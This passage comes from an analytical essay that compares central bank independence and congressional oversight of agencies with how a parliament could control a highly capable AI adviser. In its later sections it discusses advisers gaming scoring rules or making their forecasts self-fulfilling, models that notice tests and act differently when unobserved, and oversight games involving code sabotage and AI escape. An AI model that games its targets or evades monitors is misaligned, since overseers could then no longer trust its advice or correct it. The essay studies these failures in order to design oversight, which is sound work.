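| Banker with Walsh's contract | 0.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 11.0 |

Rogoff's banker does better than the rigid law because he can still respond a little to shocks. The best λ for such a banker is about 0.14 in this example, so the government should not choose someone who ignores output altogether. Appointing the banker with a λ of 0.1 is better for the government than keeping the decision itself, unless the standard deviation of the shocks is above 6.6% of output, which is far larger than an ordinary recession.

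New Zealand came closest to adopting such a contract. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the governor of the central bank signed a public agreement on an inflation target, at first 0 to 2%, and the governor could lose his job for missing it. Inflation rose above the range in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job. Bennett McCallum pointed out in 1995 that a contract like Walsh's only moves the problem, because the government that has to impose the penalty is the one that wanted the inflation. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, had a more basic objection. He wrote in 1998 that he and his colleagues had aimed for normal output, which would make both *k* and the inflation bias zero.

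The model does not include expertise. A government that understood the economy as well as its central bank does would face the same temptation. The case for independence therefore rests on a fault in the principal, here the government, and gives a legislature no new way to check an agent who knows more than the legislature does.

### The terms of the bargain

Central banks usually accept a narrow mandate and a published target in return for their independence. Economists distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose what to aim for, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to achieve it. The Bank of England has only instrument independence. The government sets the inflation target, now 2%, and a committee at the Bank sets the interest rate. The governor and other officials testify regularly to Parliament, and the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor whenever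 inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point.

The Federal Reserve has more latitude. Congress told it to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", but the Fed decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation. When the employment and inflation goals conflict, its officials also decide how much weight to give each, in effect choosing λ.

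A member of Parliament can compare inflation with the Bank of England's 2% target without understanding the Bank's models, but she can't tell from the comparison why the Bank missed the target. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, after a pandemic and a surge in energy prices. The Governor explained the miss at length in open letters to the Chancellor, but a member would have needed to know a good deal of economics to judge how much of it was the Bank's fault.

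Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may legitimately hand power to people it cannot easily remove. He would allow it only if the legislature can state the goal clearly, society's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled, and politicians would otherwise struggle to keep their commitments. The agency's instruments must also work, and it must not have to make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Outside experts must be able to debate its decisions, and the legislature needs committees that can oversee it. Tucker also wants agencies to publish the principles they will follow when using their discretion, and wants legislators to settle in advance who decides what in an emergency.

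These conditions are demanding, and critics doubt that central banks meet them. Raising interest rates puts some people out of work to protect the value of other people's savings. When central banks bought government bonds after 2008, they pushed up the prices of shares and houses, which richer households own more of. Rogoff's banker is also undemocratic, because the government appoints him for not sharing its preferences. Defenders reply that the legislature chose this arrangement and can repeal it.

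American history partly supports that reply. The first two national banks each had a 20-year charter. Congress let the first lapse in 1811 and created the second bank in 1816. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson, who thought the bank served the rich, vetoed an early renewal of its charter, and voters re-elected him. Both banks were independent in their daily work but needed politicians' consent to continue. The Federal Reserve's present charter has no expiry date, so its opponents would need to pass a law to abolish it.

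### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of about 3% a year. New Zealand and Spain, which had two of the least independent, averaged about 8%. Neither the level nor the variability of growth and unemployment showed a clear relationship with independence. Independence seemed to lower inflation without making growth or unemployment worse or more variable. This is a better result than in Rogoff's model, where the banker lets output fall further in recessions.

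Sixteen countries are too few to separate the effect of independence from other differences between countries such as Germany and Spain. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial sector opposed to inflation could produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron accounted for factors such as openness to trade and found that independence no longer predicted inflation. For poorer countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that the independence granted by law was a poor predictor of inflation, but that countries that changed central bank governors more often had higher inflation. That link is ambiguous, because high inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan reviewed 59 studies in 2010 and concluded that journals had favoured positive results, but that a real effect remained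 after allowing for this.

Current indices cover far more countries but still mostly score statutes, which can differ from practice. Davide Romelli's index, updated in 2024, scores the laws of 155 countries on 42 criteria from 1923 to 2023 and shows that legal independence has generally kept rising. Carola Binder collected reports of political pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 and found that governments nearly always wanted looser policy, and that legal independence did not protect banks from the pressure. Independence probably helps somewhat, but less reliably than the early correlations suggested.

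### What to publish

Central banks have also become more open, partly to answer the democratic objections. Andrea Prat showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) that disclosing the consequences of an expert's decisions helps the principal, but disclosing the decisions themselves can backfire because it may lead experts to conform.

Suppose raising interest rates is the right decision in 70% of similar situations. An adviser is equally likely to be excellent or mediocre. An excellent adviser always reads the data correctly, while a mediocre one does so 60% of the time. The adviser doesn't know which he is, and he cares only about his reputation.

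If the public sees the adviser's recommendation but never learns whether it was right, "raise" makes him look better than "hold". Excellent advisers say "raise" more often than mediocre ones, because it is usually correct. A listener who thinks he is honest would put the chance that he is excellent at 56% if he says "raise" and at 39% if he says "hold". He therefore recommends a rise whatever the data show, and is right 70% of the time, while an honest adviser would be right 80% of the time. If the public later finds out which decision was correct, he does best by being honest. When he reads the data as favouring "hold", saying "raise" would be wrong 63% of the time, and being wrong would reveal him as mediocre.

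In October 1993 the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that the Fed had kept transcripts of its rate-setting committee's meetings since 1976. Most members had not known this. The committee soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. This created a natural experiment, because researchers can compare what members said when they thought nobody would read it with what they said once they knew it would be published.

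In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat used software to sort the words spoken at the 149 meetings of Greenspan's chairmanship into 40 topics. They compared newer members with veterans, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. Once members knew that the public would read their words, newcomers came better prepared to the discussion of the economy, covering more topics and referring to more data, which is the discipline effect. In the policy discussion, they joined less in the back-and-forth and stayed closer to Greenspan's topics, which suggests conformity. Newcomers' remarks also had more influence on what their colleagues went on to discuss, and Hansen and colleagues concluded from this that discipline outweighed conformity.

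The comparison with veterans helps rule out other causes, such as the Fed's decision in early 1994 to start announcing rate changes immediately. But topics are an indirect measure of thought, and the study does not show that the committee set interest rates any better.

A language model has no career to protect, but training could produce a similar result. The people who rate its answers during training are often like a public that never learns which decision was right. They would then give high ratings to advice that sounds like what a competent adviser would usually recommend, even if the details of the case called for something else. Rewarding the model based on outcomes would correct this, but only for subjects where the outcomes eventually become known.

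### The Supreme Court's exception

The legal basis for independent agencies in the United States changed on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025, President Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held this protection unconstitutional by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

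Chief Justice John Roberts made a version of the democratic objection, arguing that officials who carry out the law must answer to the President so that voters know whom to blame when power is used badly. He also doubted that independence frees an agency from politics, because an agency shielded from the President often becomes more obedient to Congress. Caputo agrees that accountability has eroded but thinks the Court's remedy sacrifices expertise. Similar protections at other commissions are now on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

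In *Slaughter*, the Court left the Federal Reserve aside as an institution that may have a unique role. It decided *Trump v. Cook* 5–4 the same day, in another opinion by Roberts. In August 2025 Bill Pulte, the head of the housing finance agency, had accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud, which her lawyers deny. Five days later Trump tried to fire her, the first such attempt in the Fed's 111-year history.

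The Supreme Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet that requirement. The Court also rejected the claim that judges cannot review a President's reasons for removing a governor. It said that the threshold for "cause" is substantial, and that courts should ask whether a charge shows unfitness for the job or is a way to install a "more congenial" replacement. It found the protection against removal without cause constitutional, citing the independence of the first two national banks. In a footnote, the Court warned that this reasoning might not cover new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy, so a narrow mandate now has legal as well as political value.

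The Court did not decide whether the accusation was true or would be sufficient cause, and it left Trump free to try again. In October he appointed a committee to investigate Cook. Its three members include Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic policy adviser, and it plans a closed hearing on December 14 (Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026)). Both sides have asked the lower court to pause the lawsuit (Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026)). By mid-November Cook had refused to attend the hearing, calling the process unfair (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)).

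Trump says the Fed is refusing to cut interest rates for political reasons. The Fed raised rates in September under Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had chosen as chairman, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. The Fed's independence has therefore survived so far, but an index that measures independence by scoring statutes would have recorded no change in a year when a governor's job depended on one vote at the Supreme Court.

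### Advice with a target

A parliament could give an AI adviser a published target and let it choose its methods. This would suit a very capable adviser, because members could judge the results without following the analysis. But few advisory tasks have an outcome that everyone accepts and that arrives in time.

| Task | What the parliament could score | When it would know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
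| Forecasting next month's unemployment claims | Claims filed | Weeks | Sudden shocks |
| Forecasting next year's tax revenue | Revenue collected | A year or more | Parliament may change the taxes |
| Estimating deaths prevented by a stricter pollution limit | Actual deaths compared with deaths under the old limit | Decades, if ever | Nobody observes the second number |
| Recommending a company tax | Nothing agreed | Never | Members want different things |

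Even with a good target, it takes many results to detect a small bias. Suppose errors in revenue forecasts have a standard deviation of 5%, and the adviser's forecasts are 1% too high on average. At the usual 95% confidence level, it would take nearly 100 forecasts to distinguish this bias from chance. That is eight years of monthly forecasts or almost a century of annual ones. A bias of 5% would show up after about four forecasts. Targets therefore reveal large biases much sooner than the small, persistent ones that would be most worrying in an adviser on taxes.

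Pressure to hit a target can also make the target less useful. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. In the early 1980s, for example, the British government tried to reduce inflation by limiting the growth of the money supply. Inflation fell, but the money supply grew much faster than its target, partly because the government had removed controls on banks and on moving money abroad.

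An AI adviser could meet its target in ways that parliament did not intend. Suppose a finance committee wants to avoid shortfalls, so it penalises forecasts that are too high three times as heavily as forecasts that are too low. The best-scoring forecast is then the one that revenue will exceed three times out of four, about 3.4% below the middle of the range. An adviser trained on this score would therefore be pessimistic, and members who had forgotten the scoring rule might cut spending unnecessarily. The committee could fix this by penalising both kinds of error equally. The problem would be harder to fix if the same system also advised the tax office on which companies to audit, because it could then make its forecasts come true through its advice on audits.

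A separate body must also measure the result. Central banks do not compile the inflation figures used to judge them. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the consumer price figures, and President Trump dismissed its head in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. If a parliament let its AI adviser compile the statistics as well as forecast them, the target would do little to control the adviser.

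Where a task suits a target, parliament may have good reason to insulate the adviser from politicians. Governments tend to forecast too much growth because it makes their budgets look affordable, so several countries have given forecasting to independent fiscal councils. A parliament could similarly fix an AI forecaster's standing instructions for several years and forbid the finance ministry to change them. It would also need to control the vendor's updates. Caputo proposes that an agency should have to repeat formal procedures when its AI system changes enough to amend the rule it applies. Without a similar safeguard, the vendor could replace the forecaster overnight with a different model under the same name.

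## Whether agencies comply because they are watched

Central bankers often do what their legislatures want without close supervision, and other officials may too. If so, hearings, budgets and procedures contribute less to agencies' good behaviour than people usually assume, and copying them would do less to control an AI adviser. Most of the debate among political scientists has been about one agency, the FTC.

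### The agency that ran away

In the 1970s the FTC brought antitrust cases against the largest oil and cereal companies and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. In 1979 senators attacked the agency at hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped the advertising rule and curbed the agency's powers. The press described the FTC as having escaped control while Congress was not paying attention.

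Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested that story against the view that Congress had been in control all along. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a shorter version, reports that senators on the FTC's oversight subcommittee had held hearings for a decade on subjects the agency then took up. As late as 1977, Congress was complaining that the FTC moved too slowly.

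The subcommittee's membership then changed, so that only two of its six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their votes. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell from 46 to 38. On this account, new members were reversing their predecessors' policy in the 1979 hearings.

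Weingast and Moran also compared the ratings with the FTC's cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses. They concluded that committees steer agencies through budgets, appointments and informal contact between staff, and reserve hearings for agencies they are failing to control.

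Two critics replied in *Politics and Economic Inefficiency*, a letters column in *Regulation*. Paul Chassy, a law professor, attributed the fall in Robinson-Patman cases to the departure of a chairman, Paul Rand Dixon. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution argued that the choice of cases also depended on factors inside the agency, such as relations between its lawyers and its economists. Weingast and Moran answered that professional norms could not explain why the mix of cases changed from year to year along with the subcommittee. This is a good reply to the view that norms explain everything, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. The public's growing interest in consumer protection could have changed both the subcommittee, by leading voters to elect liberal senators, and the FTC, by drawing keen young lawyers to it.

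The political scientist Terry Moe published the best-known critique in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of old student notes on his article, he objected that the theory explained how Congress might control an agency without showing that it did. Some of Congress's supposed means of control were also weak. For example, if an agency enforces a law too weakly, cutting its budget weakens enforcement further. Moe credited President Nixon with much of the FTC's activism, because Nixon's two successive chairmen dismissed staff who owed their jobs to patronage, jobs that many members of Congress had resisted losing.

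The years from 1977 to 1979 are a better test than the quiet decade before them, because the FTC and its overseers then wanted different things. An agency that feared the subcommittee should have changed course, but the FTC carried on until Congress punished it. Weingast and Moran attribute this to the many proceedings already under way, and perhaps to the stubbornness of the new chairman, Michael Pertschuk. He had been chief of staff of the full Senate committee and had written much of the legislation that the FTC enforced. His background supports their opponents, since it suggests that the agency had pleased the old subcommittee because the people running the agency agreed with the subcommittee. But the sanctions did stop the FTC, even though it no longer agreed with its overseers.

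### Three explanations for a quiet committee

Suppose a committee rarely questions an agency and the two never clash openly. The agency may obey because it fears punishment or because its staff want what the committee wants, or the committee may not know what the agency is doing. These explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same evidence.

The explanations predict different things only when something changes or someone looks closely.

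| What happens | If officials fear sanctions | If officials share the committee's values | If the committee is ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | Few hearings, no clashes | Few hearings, no clashes | Few hearings, no clashes |
| The committee's wishes change but the staff do not | The agency follows | The agency resists or drags its feet | The agency carries on as before |
| Monitoring stops | Conduct gets worse | Little change | Little change |
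| An outside expert checks everything | Few departures | Few departures | Many departures |

Suppose that all three explanations are equally likely at first, and that each implies a 90% chance of a quiet year. After twenty quiet years, or any other number, they are still equally likely. Now suppose that the committee's wishes change. The chance that the agency follows within a year is 80% if it fears sanctions and 20% under either of the other explanations. If it does follow, that one year raises the probability that fear explains its behaviour from one-third to two-thirds.

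Good tests of whether agencies comply because they are watched are rare, partly because researchers seldom observe both how closely agencies are monitored and how they behave. In *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald (2023) found that oversight by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had fallen substantially since the late 1980s, as its hearings shifted from what officials did to the policies themselves. If agencies had complied because this committee was watching, their conduct should have worsened. But MacDonald measured hearings and did not measure agencies' conduct, and other overseers may have made up for the decline.

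### When the politicians change

Dan Wood and Richard Waterman followed the output of seven agencies through the end of the Carter administration and the start of Reagan's. All seven responded to political changes. New appointments had the largest effect, while budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations mattered less.

This is strong evidence that agencies respond to politicians, but it only partly shows whether they do so out of fear or shared values. Presidents exert control by choosing appointees for their opinions. The appointees then direct career staff, who may obey because they respect the office, because they agree or because they worry about their careers. But Wood's earlier work on the EPA's enforcement of clean-air rules from 1977 to 1985 found that an agency with ample resources and enough zeal could move in the opposite direction from what its political superiors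 wanted.

A sharper test compares the same official under different presidents. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The party mix of career civil servants hardly changed, so many of them worked for a president they had probably voted against.

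Spenkuch and colleagues then studied over a million contracts handled by more than 15,000 procurement officers, who choose suppliers and monitor contracts. On average, contracts overran their expected cost by 18.6%. The overrun was about 1.1 percentage points higher when an officer served under a president of the other party than when the same officer served under a president of their own. The difference was 1.8 points for contracts of $25,000 or more and close to zero for smaller ones. The effect appeared both when Obama replaced Bush and when Trump replaced Obama.

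The officers' incentives did not seem to change. They handled about as many contracts as before, of similar size and difficulty, and the link between their results and their promotions stayed the same. In a large survey of federal employees, groups with more Democrats reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their department's mission when a Democrat was president. The survey did not ask about party, so Spenkuch and colleagues estimated it from each respondent's department, sex and minority status. Their explanation that disagreement lowers morale is therefore less certain than the change in overruns.

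The finding is evidence that shared values matter, since officers' conduct changed while their rewards did not. But officers who presumably disagreed with the president still controlled costs nearly as well as before, and the study cannot show whether professional pride or supervision was the reason. It also measures slack rather than drift. Republicans and Democrats usually agree that a bridge should not cost more than planned, but may disagree about which factories to inspect.

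### Working without a supervisor

In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), Brehm and Gates studied why public employees work as hard as they do. They combined formal models and computer simulations with surveys, observation and administrative records from federal, state and local government. They found that effort depended mainly on the kind of job employees had been recruited to do, their fellow employees and the members of the public they served, and that supervisors' power to punish had little influence.

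This fits what other workers say about themselves. *Shirking and Motivations in Firms* (Minkler, 2002) reports a national survey in which 82.7% of respondents said they were very likely to keep an agreement to work hard even if their employer could hardly monitor them. They ranked moral reasons first, ahead of enjoyment of the work, pressure from colleagues and rewards. But people tend to describe themselves generously. An experiment at call centres is more convincing because it varied how closely the employer monitored its staff. A significant share of employees took advantage when monitoring was lighter, but many others did not change their behaviour. How employees responded was related to how fairly they thought the employer treated them.

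Some scholars think such norms last only while someone can punish those who break them. Feinstein, for example, argues that oversight hearings influence agencies because legislatures can back them with sanctions. If dishonest officials prosper for long enough, honest ones may feel foolish and leave, and people who hope to cheat may apply. A few visible punishments could therefore sustain honesty among many people who never think about being punished.

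The evidence above cannot rule out that agencies comply because they are watched. The procurement officers had secure jobs, but the laws against fraud still applied to them. An experiment that reduces monitoring at a call centre shows how people react to the change, but not what happens to an institution that goes without sanctions for a generation. Norms and sanctions probably support each other, so copying only one of them is risky.

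Suppose that 90 of 100 officials would follow the law unwatched, and that inspections deter half of the other ten from breaking it. Compliance is then 95%, and observers may well credit the inspections for it. If the same inspections governed 100 agents who had no norm of following the law, compliance would be only 50%.

### Agencies too popular to challenge

Daniel Carpenter's history of American agencies suggests a fourth explanation for a quiet committee: the agency may be so well regarded that politicians dare not confront it. In his account, as Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) describe it in *Reputation-Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, an agency is autonomous when it pursues a course that neither politicians nor organised interests prefer, and they cannot or will not reverse it. Politicians give way if opposing the agency would sacrifice benefits that the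 public recognises, or if the agency has won supporters who would make opposition politically damaging. The US Post Office achieved this autonomy in the early twentieth century. It had support in both parties, and it lobbied for programmes that elected officials had not imagined and did not welcome at first.

No legislature has to grant this kind of autonomy, unlike the independence of a central bank. Carpenter and others find that it can produce good policy. Bertelli and Busuioc accept this but worry about its effect on democratic control. A legislator who investigates an admired agency gains few votes and may anger its supporters, so legislators have less incentive to oversee an agency as its reputation grows. Fire alarms may fail too, because the outsiders best placed to complain may admire the agency. An agency can even change what politicians want by building new coalitions around its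 programmes, so that its drift looks like obedience.

An admired agency may not deserve its reputation. Before the financial crisis, governments and foreign regulators respected Britain's Financial Services Authority as a model of "light touch" regulation. But it did not notice how easily one bank, Northern Rock, could run out of money, and the government later abolished the agency. In the United States, Susan Moffitt found that the FDA consults public advisory committees on its riskiest drugs. These drugs are more likely to have safety problems later, but Congress is less likely to call the FDA to a hearing about them if it has consulted a committee.

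Bertelli and Busuioc illustrate their argument with examples but do not test it. Undeserved reputations are easy to find after a disaster, and many agencies are admired because they are good at their work. In those cases, reputation helps legislators direct their limited attention elsewhere. But a legislature that has stopped monitoring an agency cannot tell whether its reputation is deserved.

An AI adviser could gain the same protection quickly. It would earn its reputation mainly on work people can check, such as finding the right article of the tax code or forecasting next month's unemployment claims. Members might then trust it on questions nobody can check, such as how much lost revenue a tax cut is worth. A committee chair who questioned that advice would have to persuade colleagues and staff who used the system every day and had rarely seen it make a mistake.

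### Training in place of recruitment

The closest AI equivalents of recruitment and professional norms are the training that gives a model its values and the customer's choice of which model to use. If recruitment and norms explain much of officials' good conduct, inspections and expiry dates for AI would be a secondary safeguard, and a parliament might find them inadequate on their own.

A developer can change a model's behaviour directly through training, whereas a personnel office has to choose among the people who apply. Park's comparison of Llama before and after alignment shows how large the change can be. But the developer makes it for all its customers at once and according to its own views. A parliament buying a model can only choose from the few on offer.

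The customer also loses the protection of having many independent workers who might notice each other's biases. Suppose each of 1,000 officials has an independent 5% chance of a serious hidden bias. About 50 will have one, and some of the other 950 may notice. If 1,000 copies of a model with the same 5% chance do the work instead, there is a 95% chance that none of them has the bias and a 5% chance that all of them do. Different instructions may make the copies behave somewhat differently, but the copies are still poor substitutes for the independent colleagues who, according to Brehm and Gates, help keep officials working.

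People who believe that norms need sanctions could apply their argument to the developer. A finished model does not start to disregard norms because other models break them unpunished, although later training may change it. But the company that trains it may take less care over its values if carelessness has no consequences. Legal liability and lost contracts could help to prevent this, even if sanctions do not affect the model itself.

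### Choosing a model for its values

Recruiters cannot see an applicant's values, but low pay can deter people who are not committed to an agency's mission more than those who are. Suppose that half the potential applicants are committed, and that low pay puts off 20% of them and 80% of the rest. Of every 100 potential applicants, 40 committed people and 10 others then apply, so 80% of the applicants are committed. An official's past is also evidence of his values, because it is hard to fake years of conduct in different jobs, much of it before anyone was considering him for this one.

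A model does not apply for its job or give up a better salary to take it, so legislators cannot infer its motives from such choices. Training also rewarded its good conduct. A system that cares about informing legislators fairly and one that has only learned what evaluators like would both give balanced answers in a test. If both pass equally often, a thousand passes would not show which one the parliament has bought, just as twenty quiet years did not show why the agency complied.

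A parliament could test an AI adviser in the ways that help to explain why agencies comply. It could change its stated wishes and see whether the advice followed, or appear to stop monitoring and see whether the advice got worse. But an adviser that follows every change of wishes may be sycophantic. And a model that suspects a test, as those studied by OpenAI and Apollo Research sometimes did, may not believe that the monitoring has stopped. Evidence from inside the model could help to show whether good behaviour comes from good values, to the extent that researchers can interpret it.

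Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a more limited goal in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that, in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. Such an agent would be loyal within the limits of core constitutional and criminal law, unlike an "AI henchman", which would help its principal commit a crime. They think developers don't need to translate statutes into computer code, because current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on the AI agents.

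This proposal would train models in one of the norms that constrain officials, who may refuse an unlawful order. Legislatures have already written the standard and courts already interpret it, so a company does not have to invent its own. A clear legal duty also gives testers something definite to check. They would still have to distinguish a model that follows the law from one that follows it only when observed. On unsettled questions, a model's own reading of a statute would also give it power.

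The proposal covers much less of an adviser's work than of an agent's. Uneven emphasis in a briefing breaks no law, and limits on discretion do not prevent it either. A parliament could pass a law to address this, for example by requiring any AI adviser to state the strongest considerations against its recommendation. A law-following model would then try to comply, but members would need to know the subject well enough to recognise when it had left out the strongest consideration.

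## What a much larger capability gap changes

Legislatures designed their controls for officials who know a subject much better than legislators do but are not much cleverer. The controls therefore rest on assumptions that seldom needed stating: that legislators can tell good proposals from bad ones with help, that their helpers do not all make the same mistakes, that officials did not create the legislators' wishes and do not write the rules they must follow, and that sanctions matter to officials and arrive in time. An AI adviser far more capable than its overseers could undermine all of these assumptions, although the evidence from present systems is thin for some of them.

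### Weak judges of strong advisers

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat it as a contest and score it with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player's rating is *g* points below the other's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*g*/400)).

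A player who is 200 points weaker wins 24% of the time, one who is 400 points weaker wins 9%, and one who is 800 points weaker wins 1%.

A model's skill at oversight may not match its general ability, so Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent. They fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ratings on a public leaderboard, and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseer's general rating were 400 points below its opponent's.

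| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains from being more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two models is defending the right answer | The judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | Both, but the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a computer program | Mainly the saboteur | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story that another model narrates | Mainly the monitor | 9.4% |

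Debate looks much better than the other methods, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The estimated success rates generally fall further as the capability gap grows.

The estimated success rates also already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed. If the game favours neither side, splitting a 400-point capability gap into two 200-point steps lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%. If the game gives overseers a 300-point advantage, the same split raises the chance from 36% to 41%. Nested oversight therefore helps most with tasks that already favour the overseer.

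These figures are rough. The models were playing roles the researchers assigned, and the sabotage was simpler than real attacks. More capable saboteurs did better mainly because their programs worked more often. When their programs worked, they were no better at hiding the sabotage than less capable saboteurs.

The overseers in those games were also models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also ran experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Some participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers. In a setup researchers call consultancy, others questioned a single copy that argued for one answer,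 right or wrong.

Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. This modestly favours hearing two advisers. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few to show that the final scores differed, and guessing after the debate would also have raised that group's score, to 50%. Confidence was a useful signal, since people in the debate and group-discussion experiments who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. A committee that acted only on such judgments would leave most questions undecided and get a quarter of the rest wrong.

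Legislators who cannot check an answer may judge it by how well it reads, which is a poor guide to its accuracy. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The models whose written answers addressed the question most directly tended to be less correct, and only about half of the legal rules the models cited were right.

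Weak judges do better when they have something to check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or logic puzzles. The same model then acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judging in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. The gap in one of these pairs was very wide, with the stronger model able to solve 62.5% of the puzzles on its own and the judge 12.5%.

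Elasky and colleagues found two conditions for this. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two pairs, neither condition held, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. With only five pairs, this is a promising hypothesis more than an established rule, but it explains why a wide gap need not defeat oversight. For example, a judge who could never have written a program can still run it on the input that the critic says will break it.

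The format of the exchange also matters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly worse. The method would give little protection against two advisers with the same bias, because they would have no disagreement to resolve.

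The most ambitious reply borrows from the mathematics of interactive proofs. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, so her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers therefore give him strong evidence of a difference he cannot see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that people similarly accept an AI's answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim.

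Such checks could work however large the gap was, but they are hard to find for the questions that legislators ask. A committee that already knows which tax returns are fraudulent can test whether an adviser can distinguish them from honest ones. Nobody has devised such a check for whether a briefing gave lost revenue its proper weight.

### Fifty observers or one

Most legislators will never test an adviser themselves, so they rely on other people to notice its errors. This works well if there are many such people and they work independently. If each of fifty observers has a 5% chance of noticing a particular error in a briefing, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If all fifty ask the same model to check the briefing, they may all notice the error or all miss it, in which case the chance falls to 5%.

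Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. Among 71 models tested on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

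Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how such agreement affects a panel's accuracy. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from nine equally skilled but independent judges.

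For a panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Kohli found a correlation (*r*) of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models would not help much, because the formula's result cannot exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit. By Kohli's measure, human panels on three sets of such questions were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, so people's errors are also correlated, but less strongly.

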